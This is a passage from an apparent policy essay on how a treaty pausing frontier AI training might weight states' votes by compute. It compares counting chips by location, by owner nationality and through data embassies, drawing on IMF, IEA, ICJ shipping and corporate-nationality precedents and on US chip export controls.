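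GDP measures what people and firms produce inside a country's borders, so a German-owned car plant in Mexico adds to Mexico's GDP. Statisticians also publish gross national income, which credits the plant's profits to Germany, but the IMF's members chose GDP for the largest part of their formula. The formula also includes reserves, and gold that a central bank keeps in a New York vault counts for the central bank's country. The formula thus assigns private production by territory and state assets by owner, which is a useful distinction for chips.

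The IMF can also work with older data. The quota data it released in September 2025 end in 2023 (IMF, 2025). National economies seldom change rank in two years, but a two-year-old count of compute would be badly out of date.

### Oil consumption or a foreign-owned asset

Neither precedent fits a data centre exactly. Burning oil uses it up, leaving nothing to take home. A chip lasts for years and has an owner, and the host country may receive little of what it produces. A French developer can train a model in Brazil and download the result, leaving behind some tax revenue and a few hundred jobs. Such a training site resembles a foreign-owned mine more than a petrol station. A site that answers queries from Brazilian users is closer to domestic consumption.

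National accounts count the mine's output in the host's GDP and the mine itself among the owner's foreign investments, so they don't settle the matter. The purpose of the vote is a better guide. A state that votes to keep a halt can enforce it at the sites on its territory by keeping them switched off, but a state that votes to lift the halt may gain nothing from winning, because the foreign owner can decline to train there. Location therefore measures a state's power to refuse training much better than its power to resume it.

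How much this matters depends on why the parties wanted weighted votes. If they mainly fear that somebody will resume too early, it is right to weight votes by the power to refuse. If weighting is a concession to the states most able to go ahead alone, a location rule gives some of that extra weight to host states that could not go ahead alone.

### Foreign staff, software and spare parts

Critics of the rule can extend this last point with a comparison between AI hardware and combat aircraft, made by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory and described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A nation that buys aircraft it cannot design or build still depends on a supplier that can cut off access. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already accepted conditions for access to AI hardware. It agreed to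 cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The argument about spare parts is the weakest part of this objection. Meta's fault record implies that at most 9 percent of chips fail each year. At that rate, a host that seized a site and received no replacements would have more than four fifths of its chips working after two years. It could also strip some machines to repair others.

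Software and staff are a more serious problem. The owner could delete the programs that coordinate the machines, or revoke the keys to them, before the host's technicians gained control. Engineers in many countries know how to set up Nvidia GPUs from scratch, but far fewer could do it with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which run mostly in data centres under their designers' control. A host that got the machines working would still need people who can train a leading model.

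Negotiators could lower the host's fraction for sites it could not run alone, but someone would then have to judge each host's technical independence at every site, and those judgments would affect votes. Since a host can stop the machines without foreign help, it is simpler to count them in full and accept that the rule overstates what some hosts could do with them.

### Votes and the choice of building site

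Companies choose where to build data centres, so a rule that counts chips by location would also let them influence which states gain voting weight. How much they could exploit this depends on what it costs them to choose one country over another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, modelled the profitability of sites in different countries and found that the time needed to get a data centre running matters most. A year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life.

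At New Carlisle's ratio of computing power to electricity, 100 megawatts supports about 64,000 H100e, or 0.4 percent of the world's stock in January 2026. Accepting a year's delay to build in a politically convenient country would therefore have cost a company more than a billion dollars for each percentage point of the vote it moved. That cost rises as the world's stock grows.

Where two countries are almost equally attractive, though, there is little to lose by choosing one over the other, and governments can change the ranking. The United States and the UAE lead it, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and getting projects running a year sooner would lift India from fifth to second. States could therefore compete for votes by speeding up permits and grid connections.

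When a company builds a data centre in India, India gains votes, but the machines also come within reach of the Indian police, so the votes move with the control they are meant to measure. Purely legal relocations are a worse abuse. In 2015 Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter, largely because a few multinationals moved intellectual property and other assets onto the books of their Irish companies. Companies could not move chips between countries this way, because chips have to be shipped, plugged in and cooled before they count.

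The home state's reaction is a stronger reason for concern. Every American-owned site abroad would add to another state's voting weight and dilute that of the United States, which would then have a new motive to refuse export licences. Refusals would hurt states that hope to attract data centres.

### Data embassies

A host can also promise not to use its authority. Estonia keeps copies of essential government data on servers at a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, in case an attack or disaster destroys the originals. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement with Luxembourg "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

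The agreement gives Estonia less than that. Its text, submitted to Luxembourg's parliament with the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), makes the premises inviolable. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment belongs to Estonia and is immune from legal process. But Estonia rents the premises from Luxembourg, and Luxembourg law applies where international and European law leave gaps. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the site is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not cover it. Estonia had wanted a separate treaty because, as Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, it did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Convention protected servers.

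Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand the equipment over to Estonia alone. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the government put out for consultation in April 2025, would open the idea to private companies. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), describes three kinds of hub, each of which could be a whole data centre or a marked-off part of one:

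| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's |
| Extended | A private operator | The guest state's |
| Virtual | A Saudi-incorporated service provider | For customers' data, that of the state where the customer is based |

For virtual hubs, the customer's home state could issue binding orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. But the Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Al Tamimi (2025), another law firm, notes that privileges for private and extended hubs would then continue as long as the agreement with the guest state provides, while virtual hubs would have a transition period, such as 120 days. Pinsent Masons also reports a clause under which nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi security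 or sovereignty. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

If chips in a data embassy counted for the guest state, two friendly governments could transfer the voting weight of an entire campus by signing an agreement, and the location rule would lose its main protection against manipulation. The IEA does have a rule like this for oil. Under the annex to the treaty text at Likumi.lv, members may count oil stored abroad toward their required emergency reserves if the host's government has agreed not to impede its transfer in an emergency. Estonia's data embassy arrangement meets a comparable standard. However, overcounting one member's oil takes nothing directly from the others, whereas overcounting one state's chips would reduce the other states' share of a fixed total of votes.

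A narrow exception to counting chips where they stand is defensible. The guest's government must own the hardware, as Estonia does, which matches the IMF's treatment of reserves. The notice period must be long enough for the guest to rebuild elsewhere. The host must give up its claim to the chips, and the guest must admit inspectors, since the host's officials could no longer let them in. An Estonian room full of accelerators would qualify, but a Saudi virtual hub would not, because a Saudi company would still hold the chips even though foreign law covered the customers' data, and the 120-day notice period is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

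### Iranian strikes and the UAE's campus

Counting chips by location exposes a state's voting weight to local events, above all to war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and Brookings reports that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

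By then the UAE was rethinking a much larger project, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus on about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi that would be one of the biggest outside the United States. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report that The Straits Times carried on September 11, that the government was revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

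Spreading the chips around the UAE would not change its votes under a location rule, unless the treaty counted only large clusters and some of the new sites fell below the minimum. Delay would reduce its votes a great deal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested a scenario in which war slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half, and the UAE dropped to fourth in their ranking. The effect on voting weight is harsher because, if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, hardware that would have made up 4 percent of it on the planned opening day makes up only about 1 percent eighteen months later.

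The war also showed that counting chips can conflict with protecting them. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that had not been public. A census by location needs this information for every large site in the world, and an enemy could use the register as a target list. States at risk would probably insist that only the inspectorate see the addresses. Halls inside mountains would also be harder to spot and measure from outside.

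### Destroyed, moved and seized chips

Suppose state P hosts 60 percent of the world's compute and wants to lift the halt, which takes two thirds of the votes. State Q hosts the other 40 percent and is opposed. If the census simply drops destroyed hardware, P has to destroy only a quarter of Q's chips:

60 ÷ (60 + 30) = 66.7%

P then has its two thirds. Sabotage would work as well as missiles, and P would not need to admit to either.

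The parties can remove this incentive by letting Q keep its votes for a fixed period, perhaps two years, while it rebuilds. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly let a state immediately replace a ship lost by accident. The grace period should apply whatever the cause of the loss, because the parties might never agree on who was responsible for an explosion. Inspectors would still need to see the wreckage, since an owner could report chips as destroyed and install them somewhere else.

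The problem hardly arises under a frozen census, because destroying chips doesn't change the count. The IEA similarly shares out oil based on consumption over the latest four quarters with available data, and keeps that base period fixed until the emergency measures end.

Damage that owners can repair calls for a milder remedy, which is to average the count over twelve months, as the IMF does for reserves. A one-day count would give no weight to a site that had no power on the census date, even if it had run for the rest of the year. An average would reduce the site's weight only in proportion to the days it had no power.

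Annual averaging also helps with chips that move between states. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while a system such as Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A company could ship portable chips to a sympathetic state shortly before a one-day count. With an annual average, a chip that ran for nine months in one state and three in another would count as 0.75 of a chip for the first and 0.25 for the second. Time in transit would not count for any state. The IEA similarly counts oil in tankers in port toward emergency stocks, but not oil in tankers at sea.

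A location rule gives a government no voting incentive to nationalise a foreign company's data centre, because the government already has the votes for chips on its territory.

Military occupation is the hardest case. Suppose P's army takes the part of Q that holds a quarter of Q's chips. If the votes for those chips pass to P, it has 70 percent. If nobody may cast them, P has 66.7 percent of the rest, the same as if it had bombed the sites. P stays at 60 percent only if Q keeps the votes. Q would then have votes for chips it cannot reach, which contradicts the rule's rationale, but under either alternative an army could end the halt. A grace period would only postpone the choice between rewarding the conquest and continuing to count chips for a state that had lost them.

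## How the International Court of Justice counted merchant ships

Coffee exports and oil consumption count for the country where they take place. Merchant ships spend much of their time outside any country's territory, so states need another way to decide which country to count them for. In 1959 states took a disagreement about this to the International Court of Justice. *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) is the Court's advisory opinion on how to credit privately owned ships to states when seats on an international committee depend on the answer. It is probably the closest legal precedent for a compute-weighted vote.

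The organisation in the title, IMCO, was the United Nations agency for shipping and is now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Its founding convention of 1948 created a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 members, which made recommendations on matters such as ship construction and preventing collisions. Article 28(a) required IMCO's Assembly to elect all 14 from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety". At least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The rest would represent the major regions and other interests, such as countries that supplied many sailors. The convention did not define "ship-owning".

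### The election of January 1959

When the Assembly first met, IMCO's Secretary-General gave it a list of the members ranked by registered tonnage, the total size of the ships on each state's register. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. The tonnage figures came from Lloyd's Register of Shipping, a private publication, and nobody disputed them.

Both states ran what critics called flags of convenience, registers open to foreign owners seeking low taxes and light supervision. Osieke (1979), in *Flags of Convenience Vessels*, dates the practice to the end of the First World War. Some European shipowners resented the competition, and seafarers' unions complained of low standards and lost jobs. In December 1958, a month before the Assembly met, the unions organised an international boycott of such ships.

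The United Kingdom proposed filling the eight places by voting on each state separately, in the order of the list, until eight had won a majority. Liberia and the United States tried and failed to amend the proposal so that the tonnage figures would determine the result. Liberia then lost its vote by 11 to 14, with 3 abstentions, and Panama lost by 9 to 14, with 5 abstentions. The states ranked ninth and tenth took their places. Four days later the Assembly agreed to ask the Court whether it had constituted the committee lawfully.

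### Registered tonnage or ownership by nationals

Liberia, Panama and the United States argued that the register was the only test. They said the Assembly had to identify the eight largest fleets and elect those states automatically. The American delegate added that the two excluded states together had 15 percent of the world's active fleet, so a safety committee could hardly do without them. American companies owned many of those ships, but the United States gained nothing for itself by crediting them to Liberia and Panama, since it had a place among the eight anyway.

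The other side agreed that Liberia and Panama were not really large ship-owning nations, but not on what to measure instead. Norway offered a definite formula, which started from the flag and corrected for ownership:

owned tonnage = tonnage under the state's flag − foreign-owned tonnage under that flag + its nationals' tonnage under other flags

If a state has 10 million tons on its register, 9 million of them foreign-owned, and its nationals own another 500,000 tons under other flags, it would count for 1.5 million tons by owners' nationality. The same correction converts a count of chips by location into a count by nationality, by subtracting the foreign-owned chips on the state's territory and adding the chips its companies own abroad.

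Britain wanted the Assembly to use its own judgment. Its delegate said that ships had "really to belong" to a country, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety. But he opposed looking up the names and nationalities of shareholders, which would introduce an "unnecessarily complicated criterion". The Netherlands held that the term "ship-owning nation" was unsuitable for legal analysis, and that a state did not become one just because its own nationals owned a fleet. France objected to the source of the data, arguing in the International Court of Justice's *Written Statements* that private shipping statistics had no legal force and that their publishers neither checked nor guaranteed the figures.

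The French objection is fair, and it would apply to today's estimates of chip holdings, which also come from private researchers, but it is an argument for better data. The British and Dutch position would have let a majority decide, state by state and without any fixed measure, whose ships counted. If a compute treaty likewise did not define how to measure "compute held", the voting weights would depend on an earlier vote that was not weighted by compute.

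### The Court's reasoning

On 8 June 1960 the Court ruled, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not constituted the committee in accordance with the convention.

The Court first rejected the claim that the Assembly had a free choice, reading Article 28(a) in its ordinary meaning and in context. Under the article, the eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, which the Court read as mandatory. The word "elected" covered all 14 members, but for these eight the Assembly only had to determine which states qualified. It could not reject one for lacking an interest in maritime safety, because having one of the eight largest fleets was itself the required interest. If the Assembly could judge such things for itself, most of the article would be superfluous.

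The drafting history supported this reading. A 1946 draft gave the largest ship-owning nations at least nine of 12 seats. India wanted them to have less control, an alternative draft lowered the figure to seven of 12, and the negotiators settled on eight of 14. The largest ship-owning nations kept a majority in every version. The word "elected" replaced "selected" in the first days of March 1948, apparently without discussion, so it was unlikely to have the special significance later attached to it in the dispute.

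The Court then had to decide how to measure the size of a state's fleet. The choice was between registered tonnage and tonnage beneficially owned by the state's nationals, since nobody could seriously argue that the state itself had to own the ships. A ship's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately profit from it, whoever's name is on its papers.

Other articles of the convention suggested counting ships by registration. Under Article 60, the convention took effect once 21 states had joined, seven of them with at least a million gross tons each. The UN's lawyers had applied this test using Lloyd's Register, without asking who owned the ships. The English text of Article 60 refers to states that "have" tonnage, but the French and Spanish texts use the same verb there as for the "ship-owning" nations of Article 28(a). The Assembly had chosen Japan and Italy for IMCO's Council under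 Article 17(c) because of their registered tonnage, and had based each member's dues under Article 41 mainly on registered tonnage.

Of these examples, the dues are the best evidence. The Assembly adopted the scale of dues on 19 January 1959, four days after it had refused Liberia a seat, so Liberia had to pay for ships that its opponents said were not really Liberian. Nobody had much reason to bring up ownership when the convention came into force, or when the Assembly chose Japan and Italy, whose fleets probably ranked high on either measure.

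The Court also compared how easy the two measures would be to administer. It said the nationalities of shareholders and other beneficial owners would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure", and quoted the British delegate's remark about complication to counter his own side's argument. It called registered tonnage "practical, certain and capable of easy application".

Counting ships by registration was also the usual practice in shipping. Under the Load Line Convention of 1930, which governs how deeply ships may be loaded, a ship belongs to the country whose government registered it, and other safety treaties had similar rules. Lloyd's Register for 1948, the year of the IMCO Convention, listed the totals for each flag under the heading "Countries where owned".

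The last argument was that excluding a state with jurisdiction over a large part of the world's tonnage would defeat the committee's purpose. IMCO could only make recommendations, so it needed such states to cooperate.

### The dissents and the genuine link

*Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad* (1960) argues that the word "election" implies a choice, and that the Assembly first had to decide which states had an important interest in maritime safety and only then take the eight largest ship-owning nations from among them. Klaestad thought the French text was clearer on this than the English, because it refers back to "these countries". He also accused the majority of making the mistake it had warned against, since its reading gave the words about an important interest no effect on the eight seats. He did not say which measure was right.

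Moreno Quintana (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, did address ownership. He argued that registering a ship is an administrative act, whereas a merchant fleet is an economic reality that serves the needs of a national economy. In his view, the flag should stand for a country's economic independence and not for the interests of "third parties or companies", and a genuine link between a ship's owner and its flag connects the fleet to the country. He took the idea of a genuine link from Article 5 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which requires such a link between a ship and its flag state, and requires that state to control the ship effectively.

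The majority declined to examine the genuine link, which was irrelevant once registered tonnage alone decided the matter. The convention Moreno Quintana relied on was not yet in force, and it left the link undefined. Osieke quotes one critic who called the concept "vague and undefinable". In 1977 the staff of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggested what a definition might contain. Nationals of the flag state would own a substantial part of the ship. The owning company would be managed in that state, with nationals as its principal officers, and would pay tax there on its profits. The state would also fully control the ship's standards and the qualifications of its crew.

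Most of these conditions concern the company rather than the ship, so applying them requires deciding what determines a company's nationality. All of the conditions must be met, so the same rule for chips would not count the American-owned GPU in Brazil for any state.

### From eight seats to a committee of the whole

The Assembly complied on 6 April. Its resolution, IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961), dissolved the committee, ordered a new one in line with the Court's interpretation, and confirmed everything the old one had done since 1959. Confirming past decisions would be harder after a vote to lift a halt, because no later resolution could undo a training run.

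Liberia got a seat on the new committee and Panama did not, according to *Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, a contemporary summary of the Assembly's session. Under the Court's test, Panama could claim a seat only while it ranked among the first eight, and it may have dropped out, since Osieke mentions a temporary fall in flag-of-convenience tonnage after the boycott.

The member states soon rewrote the article. IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965) enlarged the committee to 16 members and had the Assembly choose eight of them "from among the ten largest shipowning States", so the Assembly could lawfully pass over two of the ten. The amendment took effect in 1968 and still did not define "shipowning". In 1974 the members replaced the whole article with a sentence admitting every member state to the committee.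 The formula the Court had interpreted was in use for less than twenty years, even in its amended form. IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* presents these changes as a response to the growing number of developing countries in the organisation, and to complaints that the traditional shipowning nations dominated it.

### Tonnage thresholds in maritime treaties

Registered tonnage continued to help determine when maritime treaties took effect. The 1974 treaty on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS) could take effect only after at least 25 states had joined, with merchant fleets that together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Such a threshold prevents a treaty from binding only a minority of the world's ships while the rest compete under looser rules.

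SOLAS also uses tonnage in later decisions, which makes it more relevant to a halt. Most amendments to its technical rules take effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have half of the world's gross tonnage. In effect, this gives states a veto weighted by privately owned ships, with each ship counted for the state that registers it.

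A compute treaty could come into force only when states with, say, 80 percent of the world's compute had joined, and it could let states with a certain share block the lifting of a halt. Either clause needs a rule for attributing compute to states, but the exact shares matter only near the threshold, whereas in a proportional vote any change in a state's share changes its voting weight.

Thresholds can also protect the states that benefit from the existing count. In 1986 a UN conference adopted a convention to strengthen the link between ships and the states whose flags they fly. It needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to join, and it has never come into force.

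### Flags and owners in 2026

The gap between the two readings is now enormous. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives figures for the start of the year in deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry:

| Largest by flag | Million deadweight tons | Largest by owner's country | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
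| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |
| Together | 1,115 | Together | 1,017 |

The three largest registers have about 45 percent of the world total of about 2,500 million, and the three largest owners have about 41 percent. No country is in both columns. The three registers together are close to a blocking share under SOLAS, although the treaty counts gross tonnage. The two counts cover slightly different sets of ships because the ownership figures leave out vessels under 1,000 gross tons.

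Greece best illustrates the difference between counting ships by owner and counting them by flag. New Republic Liberia's *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong* reports that the Greek flag ranked tenth in the world by tonnage in November 2025. A year earlier, Greek owners had 5,124 ships, of which only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to The Greek Herald's *Greece remains world’s maritime powerhouse in 2025*. Greece would have no guaranteed seat under the Court's reading of the original article, although it is the world's largest shipowning country.

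The registers that the Assembly tried to exclude have kept growing. Osieke gives the main flags of convenience 19 percent of the world's tonnage in 1971 and 28 percent in 1976. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, which uses a somewhat different list of registers and counts carrying capacity, puts the ten largest at 55 percent. The growth came from owners seeking lower taxes and cheaper crews, not from committee seats. In the 1970s, an American-flagged tanker had a payroll of about $1.75 million a year, against roughly $240,000 for a Filipino crew.

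Britain's claim that Liberia and Panama could add little to maritime safety looks weaker now than it did in 1959. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that each has at most one potential negative mark on the International Chamber of Shipping's 19 criteria. The Chamber represents shipowners, who use these flags, but its criteria include port inspection records and treaty ratifications, which outsiders can check.

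### Flag states and host states

The Court's argument from purpose, that a safety body needs the states with jurisdiction over most of the tonnage, supports counting chips for the host state. A ship's registration identifies the state with jurisdiction over it because, with few exceptions, only the flag state may enforce rules aboard a ship on the high seas. A data centre is within its host state's jurisdiction wherever its chips are registered. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the Court's rule literally, by creating a register of chips and counting each chip for the state that registers it.

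A literal copy of the Court's rule would also be easy to abuse. Osieke quotes a 1970 British committee of inquiry, chaired by Lord Rochdale, which found that owners using flags of convenience could usually register a ship at a consul's office abroad, paid little more than a registry fee and an annual fee, and could leave the register at will. Sanctions have since encouraged some owners to change flags repeatedly, a practice that WorldPorts' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* calls flag-hopping. The IMO is also preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly because of fraudulent registrations, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). Registration is now a less certain criterion than the Court found it in 1960. If votes followed a register of chips, an owner could move a campus's voting weight from one state to another by filling in a form,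 without moving any machines.

The Rochdale committee's description should also worry supporters of a location rule. It described the typical flag-of-convenience state as a small power with no conceivable national need for all the ships on its register, and with neither the power nor the administrative machinery to impose rules on them. A small state with a vast foreign-owned data centre campus fits the first half of that description. It fits the second half less well, because it is easier to impose rules on a data centre that can't leave the state's territory than on a ship that may never call at its ports.

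Liberia is an example of how a state may use weight that it derives from foreign assets. According to the Liberian Registry's *IMO Council Category A Member*, diplomats and advisers from the registry's offices in the United States and London take part in Liberia's work at the IMO. A host state that owed its votes to an American hyperscaler might take the company's advice on how to cast them.

### What drafters can do that the Court could not

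The Court was interpreting an agreed text. It held only that the negotiators of 1948 must have meant registration, not that registration was the fairest way to allot influence. Negotiators of a compute treaty can instead define "compute held" outright, name the source of the figures and the census date, and provide a way to settle disputes about individual sites. The IMCO case is also another reason to let the weights take effect automatically, because the dispute began when the Assembly voted on each place separately, which let 14 states reject an answer they disliked.

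A compute treaty could also discourage states from exaggerating their holdings by basing their dues on the same chip count that fixes their votes. IMO, as IMCO is now called, still bases members' contributions mainly on tonnage, which no other part of the UN system does. Under a similar rule, each additional chip a state reported, real or not, would raise its dues. The dues would have to be large to deter anyone, though, since a vote on resuming frontier training could be worth far more than a share of an inspectorate's budget.

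The Court's practical objection to counting by ownership is also much weaker now. In 1960, tracing the beneficial owners of the world's ships seemed hopeless. UNCTAD now publishes fleet totals by owner's country every year, leaving out only the smaller vessels, whose true owners are not always known. Chips should be easier in one respect, because a handful of hyperscalers own so many of them. A compute treaty could credit most of these companies' chips to states once it settled each company's nationality.

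## Counting chips by the nationality of the company

A nationality rule counts the Nvidia GPU in the Brazilian data centre towards the home state of the company that owns it. The legal owner is Brazilian but its ultimate parent is American, so the parties can't apply the rule until they agree on what decides a company's nationality.

Supporters of the rule can begin with the power to resume training, which is where counting chips by location is weakest. The American parent employs the engineers and controls the software, and American law binds the parent. If the United States lifted its ban on large training runs, the company could resume training at home and in any host state that allowed it.

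The rule also means that where a company builds its data centres doesn't affect any state's voting weight. If an American company builds in India instead of Texas, its chips still count toward the United States. The US government therefore wouldn't lose votes by granting the export licence, and India wouldn't gain any by speeding up the permits.

### The reach of a home state

Under the nationality principle of jurisdiction, a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. It enforces such rules through what it can reach at home, such as the parent company's executives, bank accounts and licences. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, would bar "United States persons" from certain deals with foreign companies working on listed technologies and require them to report others.

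The best-known law of this kind for data centres is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. In December 2013 a federal court in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the statute then in force did not apply to data stored abroad. Congress amended the statute through the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

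The Act is an imperfect model for a voting rule. It covers any provider under American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company with enough business in the country, so it does not depend on nationality alone. It also deals with data, which a provider can often copy from its own offices. A provider can similarly halt a training run by remote command, but it cannot keep one going from its offices after the host has cut the power.

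Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call the companies that run data centres "jurisdictional hooks". Following earlier work, they suggest that such companies could keep records of compute use for their home governments, verify what AI developers have promised, and enforce rules against them. They expect the home state would usually have to negotiate its jurisdictional claims with the host state.

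### Barcelona Traction and the place of incorporation

The classic case on corporate nationality concerns Barcelona Traction, Light and Power, a holding company set up in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish assets passed to new owners. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian nationals who, it said, held the great majority of the shares.

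In February 1970 the International Court of Justice dismissed the claim by 15 votes to 1. It held that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws the company is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. That state was Canada, which had stopped pressing the company's case years before. The Court noted that some states also look for local management or local shareholders, but found that no such test was generally accepted. It also worried that letting every shareholder's government bring a claim would cause confusion, since the shares of international companies are scattered and often change hands.

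Anyone can check where a company is incorporated, which is useful in an agreement between rivals, but the test otherwise suits chips poorly. The GPU's legal owner is incorporated in Brazil, so the GPU would count for Brazil, as it does under the location rule. The two rules would give different results mainly where a group holds its machines through a subsidiary in a third state, perhaps chosen for its taxes. That state would then have votes for hardware it neither hosts nor controls, and the group could move those votes to another state by filing paperwork.

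The UN's International Law Commission later included an exception for shell companies in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. A company takes the nationality of another state if its management and financial control are both located there, foreigners control it, and it does no substantial business where it is incorporated. The exception would apply to a company that exists only on paper in a tax haven, but the Brazilian subsidiary would remain Brazilian because running a data centre is substantial business.

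### Five tests and one company

Suppose an Irish company whose managers work in Singapore owns 100,000 H100e. A Dutch company managed from Amsterdam owns all of the Irish company. American investors hold 55 percent of the Dutch company's shares and its Indian founder holds 15 percent, but the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one. The founder therefore has 150 of every 235 votes, or 64 percent.

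| Test | Fact that decides | State that gets the 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Where the chips' legal owner is registered | Ireland |
| Headquarters | Where the legal owner's managers work | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | Home of the company at the top of the chain | Netherlands |
| Majority of shares | Nationality of those who own most of the parent | United States |
| Effective control | Nationality of whoever can outvote the rest | India |

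Most real groups are less awkward than this, and for a typical hyperscaler at least the last company in the chain is easy to place. But the tests fail in different ways. A share test may give no answer, because a listed company can have 40 percent American shareholders, 35 percent European and the rest from elsewhere. Someone would also have to trace the owners behind the index funds and custodian banks that hold shares for millions of savers. American sanctions law uses a share test, treating a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, but the authorities only have to look for particular owners.

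The votes should measure state control, but the effective control test depends on which person controls the company. Here that person is a private citizen, and India may have little hold over an emigrant who runs a Dutch company from Amsterdam. The Dutch government can enforce its orders against the parent far more easily.

That makes the ultimate parent the most sensible starting point, but the test also needs a rule for the parent's own nationality, because its registered office and its executives may be in different countries. In 2015 Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, became an Irish company by merging with a smaller one registered in Ireland, while its operational headquarters stayed in Minneapolis. After such a merger, American tax law still treats the new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of it and the group does no substantial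 business in its new country. Negotiators could write a similar rule, under which a parent kept its old nationality until its management and much of its business had really moved.

### Headquarters in American chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that licenses exports, has applied a nationality test to AI chips since November 2023. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a company, wherever its data centre is, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a state under an American arms embargo, such as China.

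BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, used the same test more widely. It required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions for the United States and 18 partners. A buyer in one of these countries qualified for the main exception only if its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters were also in these countries, so the German subsidiary of an Emirati company did not qualify.

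Companies from the favoured group could also apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. It came with limits on where they put their chips:

| Where the chips are | Largest share of the group's total compute |
|---|---|
| Outside the United States (American companies only) | 50% |
| Outside the 19 favoured countries | 25% |
| In any one country outside the 19 | 7% |

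BIS calculated the total across the corporate group, including every parent and subsidiary. An American group with 2 million H100e would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States and could have put no more than 140,000 in the UAE. The rule assigned chips to a company by ownership and then limited where the company could put them.

On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organisation, compared two companies building in the UAE. Microsoft could obtain one authorisation to build in the UAE and elsewhere. G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, would need a separate authorisation for each country, under different caps. Neighbouring halls with identical chips could therefore have faced different limits because their owners were headquartered in different countries.

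The Diffusion Rule never really operated. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in place, and the government's online code of regulations still contained the headquarters test in August 2026 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), Congress's audit office decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

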